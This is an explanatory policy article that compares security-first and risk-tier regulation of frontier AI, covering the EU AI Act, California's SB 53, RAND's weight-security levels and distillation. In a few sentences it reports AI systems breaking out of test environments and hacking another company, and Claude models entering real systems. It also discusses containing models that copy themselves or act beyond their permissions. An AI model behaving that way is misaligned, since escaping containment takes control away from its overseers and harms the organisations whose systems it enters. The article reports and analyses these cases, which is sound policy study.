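# Security-First and Risk-Tier Approaches to Regulating Frontier AI

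## Frontier AI regulation and the two designs compared

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law and official policy that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. The European Union's AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI statute, entered into force in August 2024, and the first US state laws on such models followed in 2025. These rules draw on two designs. A security-first design centers on duties to protect powerful models from theft and tampering and to keep attackers from using them. A risk-tier design sorts AI systems or models into classes of risk and sets heavier duties for the higher classes. Both names describe families of proposals and are not settled legal terms, and most real laws borrow from both.

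### Models, weights and the people who handle them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The term excludes a program that can only read X-rays. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so it stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten companies that build frontier models in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

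Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "near the highest capability", and they have often used training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor measure of danger. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons before it answers and that could beat many frontier models of the time at coding and mathematics.

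Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between artificial neurons and so determine how the network turns an input into an output. The weights contain much of what the developer paid for, and they are stored in files that can be copied. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it.

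A stolen model is first of all a commercial loss for its developer. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves customers, points out that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or sell access to the model at negligible cost, after the developer had spent months of engineering and millions of dollars on it. The paper also explains that the weights are hard to keep in one place because the model serves customers from rented chips and shared data centres, often far apart. The same weights stay in use there, unchanged, for millions of requests.

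The theft of a model's weights also puts the public at risk. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and these safeguards are often stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, reports that relatively few fine-tuning examples are enough to remove them while leaving the model's full capabilities intact. A thief could then give the unrestricted model to anyone. Someone who tricks a model with a clever prompt gets only some harmful answers, and the developer still runs the model.

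Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, give some idea of what happens after a closed model is stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models have benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources, but that nobody can recall them after release and people can run them where no one is monitoring. A stolen model is in roughly the same position, except that only the thief benefits and the developer may not know about the theft.

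The organisation that trains a model is its developer. The AI Act uses the term "provider", which also covers a firm that has someone else build a model and then markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hospital that drafts letters with a chatbot is therefore a deployer, while a patient who asks the same chatbot about a rash is a user. One product can involve several companies. For example, a laboratory might train a language model, a software firm might build a tool on top of it for sorting job applications (which makes that firm a provider too), and an employer might buy and deploy the tool. The job applicant has none of these roles but may have the most to lose if the tool sorts applications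 badly.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party. The law treats a developer's use of its own model, often before public release, separately as "internal use". Large developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Events have since made the provisions on internal use look more important. In *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in July that, by OpenAI's account, its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another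 AI company.

### What a duty looks like under each design

The clearest security-first duty is to protect model weights from theft. Under SB 53, a company that trains frontier models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that covers its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, to prevent both outsiders and its own staff from altering or transferring them without authorisation. Lawmakers who focus on duties of this kind have an adversary in mind, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group. How customers will use the model matters little to these duties, and the weights need the same protection whether the model will sort job applications or write verse.

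A risk-tier design can cover harms that involve no attacker. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the "high-risk" uses, the second-highest of the Act's four levels. Before selling such a tool, the provider will have to carry out a conformity assessment to show whether it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission is concerned that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. A hiring tool can cause this kind of harm even when it works as its maker intended and its weights are secure.

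A use-based tier is a risk class that depends on what a system is for, such as hiring. A capability-based tier depends on what a model can do, or on a stand-in such as training compute. The AI Act has both kinds. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the law as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

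Security-first and risk-tier are ideal types that help in analysing mixed laws, and no legislature has enacted either in pure form. The AI Act is the standard example of a tier law, yet it contains a security duty. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The explanatory passage in the European Commission's *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Conversely, SB 53 combines its security rules with tiers. Its weight-security provision applies only above a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and it allows a developer to set several tiers of dangerous capability in its framework.

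CSIS found the same mixture when it compared nine frameworks: six US state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for a written safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risks and some form of publication. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures.

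The better test of which design a law follows is therefore how its duties depend on one another, since a list of them won't reveal the design. Under the AI Act, a company owes this cybersecurity duty only because its model is in the systemic-risk class. A law closer to the security-first type would start with protecting the model and use tiers only to set how strong the protection must be. SB 53 fits neither description well, since so much of it concerns disclosure. Some proposals fall outside the comparison altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large AI developers as companies, whatever the properties of any one model, partly because some risky activities, such as the handling of secret algorithms, are not properties of a model.

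### From the AI Act to December 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about risk levels. The member states and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, so the finished Act has one scheme for systems and another for models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending regulation pushed back the deadlines for high-risk systems. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

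While Europe was phasing in its tiers, official language in Britain and the United States turned away from "safety". On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's focus as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is unclear how much changed in practice, because Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work would not change, and its chair said that security had been the focus from the start. The institute's work also still went beyond malicious misuse. Ten days later a minister told Parliament that the country had to consider risks from the models themselves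 as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to that work (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it, though the change is often described as the same as the British one. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. That reading fits the statement's tone, but CAISI's tasks are closer to those of its British counterpart. It was to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity,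 biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. The two governments therefore converged on testing for security risks, but neither renaming placed a duty on any company.

Binding rules in the United States came from the states. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. CSIS observes that the strictest proposals failed and that the laws that passed largely mirror what the industry already did. Federal interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The resulting executive order, issued in June, set up only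 a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several frontier AI bills, but none had become law.

### The terms of the comparison

Duties to guard model weights fall on the handful of companies that train frontier models, while duties based on use can extend to every employer with a hiring tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so. They add that these rules affect developers too, because compliance costs deter customers.

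The designs also differ in their reliance on deployment context, meaning who uses a model, for what, and whether it has left the developer's premises. A use-based tier requires that information. Securing the weights does not, but it also does nothing to stop a legitimate customer from using the model harmfully. Internal deployment is difficult for both designs. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and protection against outside theft does little about problems caused by the model itself while it is inside the company.

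It is still unclear whether either design reduces harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, judged it too early to assess in detail how the EU's rules for general-purpose models, SB 53 and a comparable South Korean law would affect risk management or outcomes. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Another year has added incidents and some experience with the new laws, but unevenly. For instance, the EU's rules for hiring systems, the clearest example of a use-based tier, do not apply until 2 December 2027.

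## What security obligations cover and why some put them first

People who call for AI security can mean different things. One company may worry that a spy will copy its model, another that a customer will use its model to break into a bank. Several companies have recently had to worry that a model might break into systems on its own. These dangers require different duties, and a developer can handle one well while neglecting the others.

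### Three meanings of security

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, published by the Center for AI Policy when the British institute changed its name in 2025, explains how English speakers usually distinguish safety from security. Safety means preventing harm in general, including harm from a faulty aircraft or reactor, while security usually implies an adversary, as at an airport checkpoint. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't specify who the adversary is or what they want.

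In the narrowest sense, security obligations require a company to protect its model from theft and tampering. Most of these duties are familiar from ordinary computer security. *Foundational Security Practices*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, lists them. The company gives employees only the access their jobs require and requires at least two administrators for critical operations. It also encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, monitors its staff for unusual behaviour, and pays people to test its defences by attacking them. Protection against theft alone isn't enough, because an intruder can do harm by altering a model or poisoning its training data without stealing anything.

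Like a model's weights, the ideas behind it are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that some of these ideas fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. For such ideas, the main defence is to limit what each researcher knows, which hinders research. A frontier model's weights are easier to guard because they take up terabytes, which is too much for anyone to memorise.

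Other adversaries only want the model's help, for instance to break into a power company's network or make a chemical weapon. To prevent this, a developer has to find out what its model can do, decide who may use it and monitor how they use it. An Anthropic risk report lists the company's measures against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), later monitoring, access limits, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and weight security. Weight security belongs on the list because anyone who stole the weights would escape all the other measures.

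The third meaning concerns a model that acts outside its permissions, possibly without any human adversary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that some developers' safety frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that arise from a model's hacking ability. The duties are to isolate test environments, give the model few permissions, log what it does and be able to stop it. *After Mythos*, a national security policy memo by Rosen and Covino, proposes that US agencies give each AI agent an identifier so that staff can set its permissions, track its activity and respond if someone takes it over.

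Some security measures can also help contain a model. A limit on how fast data can leave a data centre slows a human thief, and it would also slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. But security-first proposals centre on theft and misuse, while containment is closer to what most engineers would call safety.

### RAND's five levels

A requirement to protect model weights gives little guidance unless it specifies which attackers to protect them from. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), tries to specify this. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. The report defines five classes of attacker and, with the experts'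 input, scores how feasible each method is for each class from 1 to 5. Its security levels correspond to these classes, and a defence against a given method is introduced at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
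| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
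| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

RAND's definitions are more tentative at the higher security levels. It defines SL1 as a system that can "likely thwart" amateurs, but SL5 only as one for which someone could plausibly make such a claim. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

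On RAND's scale, strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another, because a company with excellent software defences can still lose its model weights through one forgotten, poorly guarded copy. The scale matches security measures to the attackers they are likely to stop. RAND leaves companies and governments to decide which models need which level. A legislature could therefore use the scale in a risk-tier law, requiring SL3 for one class of model and SL4 for the next.

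Companies do not publish a rating on the scale, but security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't inspect most of the measures in the table. It matters less for the main conclusion, because Anthropic had said in its own August risk report that state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them (Faisal, 2026).

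*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, also places frontier companies at about SL3. Not all of these judgements are independent, since Rosen, the co-author of *After Mythos*, was also one of the newspaper's named sources. Still, none of the sources, including the companies, puts a developer at SL4. The leading developers can probably keep out a criminal gang, but probably not a determined intelligence service.

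### The argument for putting security first

In January 2025 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, argued in *Why Security Comes First* that this gap was the most urgent problem in AI policy. He called a technology secure if nobody can steal it or tamper with it, and safe if it causes no accidents, though he admitted that this simplifies things. His argument therefore concerns the first of the three meanings. Experts thought that even if AI companies tried hard, they were years from being able to stop well-resourced attacks by countries like China and Russia, while the models worth stealing were improving every few months. Brundage hoped that the experts were too pessimistic, as some had been about COVID vaccines, but conceded that he didn't have a very solid basis for this hope.

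Almost two years later the experts look about right. Spending on security could make a developer a much harder target even if the goal is unreachable, as some of the people RAND interviewed believed. Even the most advanced states rarely mount their most expensive operations, and a developer at SL4 would stop most of the standard ones, which leading states can run more than a hundred times a year.

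The opposite objection is that SL3 is enough. If so, companies have nearly reached the security they need, and improving it is no longer urgent. This was also a minority view among RAND's experts, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of its own defences. RAND also cautions against such optimism because most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, so the known cases understate how common they are.

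### Governing something that can be copied

Brundage's second reason is that other rules depend on security. "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place," he writes. Officials who want careful safety practices need to know whom to talk to, and nobody can make a model controllable while strangers are altering it.

Some rules still work after a model is stolen. A rule on hiring software binds the employer who uses it, whether the model inside was bought, downloaded or stolen. Rules that act through the developer depend much more on security. A duty to refuse requests for help with weapons, to monitor customers or to withdraw a dangerous model is useful only while the developer has the only copies. These rules matter most for the most severe misuse, since a terrorist group will not comply with requirements such as conformity assessments.

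Open-weight models raise a more difficult problem because nobody can recall them once they are released. If they are only months behind closed models, an attacker who can't steal a closed model may wait for an open one to match it. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Their figure covers the whole industry, not just open-weight models, but several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so it gives a fair idea of the wait. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

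After Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper, openly available models could already do much of the same work. If they are right, guarding Mythos protects the public less than the model's reputation suggests.

A lead of some months still has value. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that rate, a thief who skipped seven or eight months of development would gain nearly two doublings. Defenders can use the same months to repair software before the ability to attack it becomes common. Developers also often keep their most advanced models for internal use, and stealing one of those could gain a thief more than the gap between public models suggests. Security cannot keep an ability scarce for good. Its benefit depends on how well people use the extra time, which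 is why Rosen and Covino's plan combines the protection of weights with faster sharing of threat information and automated defence.

Brundage anticipated part of this. He says it is sometimes good to give everyone access to a technology, but society should at least have the option of protecting it. A developer with weak security doesn't have that option, because a thief could publish a model the developer had decided to withhold. By June 2025 Brundage was comparing AI to a liquid because it tends to spread all over the place, which suggests that he did not expect containment to be complete either.

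Developers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They don't need the weights. They ask the stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Even an SL5 data centre would not prevent distillation if anyone could pay to query the model.

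RAND counted distillation among its 38 methods of attack. Companies can make it harder by limiting how many requests one account can make, as RAND's SL3 benchmark does. But *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes how a firm can get around such limits by buying conversations that other people, who may be ordinary customers, have already had with the model.

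Distillation still gives the copier less than theft would. The copier needs its own chips, its own base model and engineers who can train it, and it can only learn from the answers the original model gives. If the original refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the copier can't learn how from that refusal. A thief gets the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has trained it not to show, and could steal a model that no customer has used. So distillation weakens the claim that guarding weights keeps a technology in one place, but it does not make guarding them pointless.

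### Who pays for a theft

Brundage's third reason is economic. A company pays for its own security, while much of the damage from a theft falls on the rest of the country or the world. A careless company may not discover the theft. If it does, the public may never hear of it, and then nobody can penalise the company. A company that does far more on security than its competitors may also slow down its research and products.

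In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much an organisation should spend on protecting information, which helps to show how large this effect could be. In the model, more spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The organisation should stop when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by one dollar.

Here is an example with invented figures. Let *z* be a developer's spending on security, in millions of dollars, and let the probability of a successful theft be

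0.4 / (0.1*z* + 1).

A developer that spends nothing faces a 40% risk, and one that spends $10 million faces a 20% risk. If a theft would cost *L* million dollars, the total expected cost is the spending plus the probability times the loss:

*z* + 0.4*L* / (0.1*z* + 1).

To find the cheapest level of spending, set the derivative with respect to *z* to zero. This gives

(0.1*z* + 1)² = 0.04*L*.

Suppose the developer would lose $1 billion, so *L* is 1,000. Then 0.1*z* + 1 is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The developer spends about $53 million and accepts a 6.3% risk of theft. Now suppose the loss to society, including the developer, is $10 billion. The square root is now 20, the best amount to spend is $190 million, and the remaining risk is 2%.

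The developer in this example is careful and well informed, but it would lose money by spending the extra $137 million, which would reduce its own expected loss by only about $43 million. That spending would reduce society's expected loss by about $432 million. The calculation already includes the developer's commercial motives to protect the model, which are why it spends $53 million rather than nothing.

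Nobody knows what the theft of a frontier model would cost society, but the best level of security spending rises much more slowly than the assumed loss. If the loss were ten times larger, at $100 billion, the best spend would be a little over three times larger, at about $622 million. A bigger weakness is the model's assumption that protection improves smoothly with spending. Real security often improves in large steps, since half an isolated data centre protects very little, and money spent on one route to the weights does nothing about the others. The model therefore gives good reason to expect too little spending, but it isn't a sound basis for setting a budget.

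*AI Security Priorities* applies the same reasoning to SL5, where each further layer of protection costs much more than the last while the benefits spread across society. It proposes that governments share the costs, guarantee purchases or provide common infrastructure, and argues that only the government has the authority and capabilities SL5 requires. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise treats the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility and "not a private business decision". Making developers liable for the full loss would also work in theory, because a developer that expected to owe $10 billion would voluntarily spend $190 million, but courts cannot award damages for a theft that nobody has noticed.

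This is a good argument for a security duty but a weaker one for putting security ahead of safety, because accidents also hurt people outside the company and developers have reasons to cut corners on both. Brundage acknowledges this and says he can't treat the comparison fully. He thinks companies have weaker incentives for security than for safety, at least at the standard they should aim for. Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so theft is easy to miss, which supports his view. But some safety failures are just as hard to notice. For example, an applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects may never find out.

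### Chips take longer than models

Brundage's last reason for starting with security is that many parts of it involve physical things, which are harder to speed up than the mostly digital work of safety. A reasonably safe model can help researchers make the next one safer, for example by improving the training process. But secure chips, new data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the time between one model and the next.

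Later work on SL5 supports his point about physical infrastructure. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, deals first with requirements that need years of planning, such as buildings, hardware and new organisational skills. It argues that work must start now for SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

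But long lead times are also an argument against the plan. Before 2029, companies will train and run several generations of models in facilities that can't keep out a leading state. If the most dangerous period comes before the secure buildings are ready, the money would have been better spent on quicker measures. RAND's advice partly addresses this problem. Organisations should normally complete one level before starting the next, but those in a hurry should begin the slow items early, alongside the easier ones. Its experts also strongly favoured an intermediate step called confidential computing, which protects weights even while a chip is using them. In 2024 they thought it feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for commercial use.

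The claim about safety is weaker. Brundage writes that a model can help to make its successor safer "if safe-ish", but someone has to establish that the first model is safe enough to trust with the work. If they get this wrong, its mistakes may pass into the next model. AI can also speed up the software side of security, for instance by finding flaws before attackers do, so safety and security differ less here than they seem to. Rosen and Covino think that fully automated researchers may exist within several years, but they do not assume that these systems will work on safety without being directed to. They want companies to reserve some of their computing power for safety and security research.

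The remaining argument is a good reason to start building early, but not to postpone safety work, and Brundage doesn't really claim otherwise. He doesn't love the idea of leaving safety until later and says that "in reality we should just be multi-tasking".

### Harm without a theft

Much of the harm that worries governments can happen without anyone stealing a model. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes people who abused Claude through its ordinary services between December 2025 and August 2026. It considers the main danger broader than new hacking tools, because AI lets attackers work faster at every stage of an operation, against more targets and with fewer resources. Accidents can also happen without theft. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems after someone had misconfigured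 a test environment.

Someone who puts security first can answer that theft would make all of this worse. Anthropic could describe those cases because it can see what its customers do with the model, but it could not see what was done with a stolen copy. Much of what a developer does against misuse therefore depends on protecting the weights. But a law that required only this protection would leave Anthropic free to ignore everything in its own report, and it would have done nothing about the misconfigured test.

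Security measures can also cause harm. The Center for AI Policy feared that Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute reflected a dangerous narrowing of focus. In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts a clash between security hawks, who cannot accept powerful AI helping enemies of the state, and people who find the likely restrictions almost as appalling. He sees the first signs in American officials' interest in limiting open-source models, the release of frontier models only to trusted partners, and the growing role of the intelligence agencies.

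Brundage's narrow definition avoids most of this, since a company can secure its weights and still sell access to everyone. Distillation makes that position harder to defend. If competitors can copy a model's abilities through ordinary conversations with it, a government that is serious about keeping those abilities in the country will want to know who the customers are and will probably want fewer of them.

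## How risk tiers sort AI systems and why

Risk tiers sort AI systems mainly by their use, because the same software can be harmless in one job and ruin someone's prospects in another. Under the EU's AI Act, the answers to a series of questions about a system's use determine whether a company may sell it and what the company must do first. By contrast, a company that guards its model weights can mostly ignore what its customers do with the model.

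### The four outcomes

Before an AI system is sorted into a risk tier, its provider has to establish first that the product is an AI system and then what its intended purpose is, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The provider largely sets that purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed only for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

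A school makes a convenient example, because it could come across software from every tier.

The first question is whether the Act bans the practice. The European Commission counts nine bans, including those on social scoring and on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act also bans emotion recognition in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school may not use cameras to infer from pupils' faces whether they are bored. Some other bans have exceptions too. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public to search for an abducted child, but they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

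The ninth ban has applied only since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban and postponed the high-risk deadlines. The ban applies to tools built for this purpose. It also applies to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Requiring providers to protect ordinary products against abuse is close to a security-first duty, although the ban sits in the highest tier of a risk-tier law.

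If no ban applies, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into this tier. One is for products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI system qualifies if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Under the Omnibus, software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

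The other route to the high-risk tier is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. The list includes exam scoring, so the school's exam scorer is high-risk.

A provider can still escape the tier if its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

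- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that checks afterwards whether a teacher's marks have drifted from their usual pattern could qualify under the third description. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work, so most CV-sorting tools will remain high-risk.

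The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, was still open for comment in July.

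Transparency duties apply to some systems outside the high-risk tier. If a teacher generates a picture of a Roman market for a history lesson, the provider of the image generator must mark the picture as artificial. The Omnibus gave providers four more months to comply for generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026.

The school's spam filter is in the lowest tier, minimal or no risk, which the Act barely regulates. The school must still support AI literacy among the staff who work with its AI systems. This duty was stricter before the Omnibus, when the school had to make its best effort to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

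### What a high-risk provider must do

The duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a company that puts a new exam scorer on the market after the first date will have to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test it before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance;
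- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check for biases and correct them;
- write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and keep it for ten years;
- build in automatic logging, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell schools how accurate the system is, where it performs poorly and what risks it has;
- design it so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop the system;
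- make it accurate, robust and secure, including against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool it;
- run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system;
- monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall it if it doesn't comply.

Security is one duty among many here, and how much is required depends on "the relevant circumstances and the risks". For a system that scores exams, the obvious attacker is someone who wants to change a grade. Protecting the language model inside the product from a foreign intelligence service that wants to copy it is a problem for the model's developer.

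The company will probably assess its own compliance. Among the Annex III uses, the Omnibus provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems. The EU wants technical standards to guide these self-assessments, and a provider that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the others were still in development.

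Under the European Union's amending regulation, a company that starts selling its exam scorer before December 2027 can keep selling the same model of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

### The track for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Customers can use the same model to score exams, write poems or look for flaws in a bank's software. The AI Act therefore has a second scheme for such models, based on what they can do. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties that have applied to all providers of these models since 2 August 2025. Providers must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

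Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market, or matters such as public health and security, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than a set amount of compute. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, evaluation should take place particularly before the model first reaches the market and should include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duties are the same whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product.

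The Act also requires the provider to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection, according to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 55*, but it doesn't specify which attackers that protection must stop. On RAND's scale, protection against the most capable intelligence services is two levels above protection against criminal syndicates and takes several more years to build, yet a lawyer could call either adequate.

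The code of practice is a voluntary document that gives providers more detail, and they can use it to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. Its safety and security chapter is one of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared.

The code has limited legal force. Under the Omnibus, the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, but a provider that follows the code is not presumed to comply, as it would be if it followed a standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models. A developer that follows the code therefore has good evidence of compliance, but less certainty than the maker of an exam scorer can expect once the standards for high-risk systems are ready.

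### Four premises and their critic

The case for use-based tiers has four premises:

1. Regulators and companies have limited time and money.
2. The risk from AI depends on what people use it for.
3. Officials can judge that risk before a system goes into use.
4. The weight of a duty should match the risk it addresses.

If all four premises are true, it makes sense to rank uses in advance and concentrate on the worst. The first is hardly controversial. The fourth is also a principle of EU law, since the treaties forbid EU measures that go beyond what their objectives require. Most of the dispute is about the second and third.

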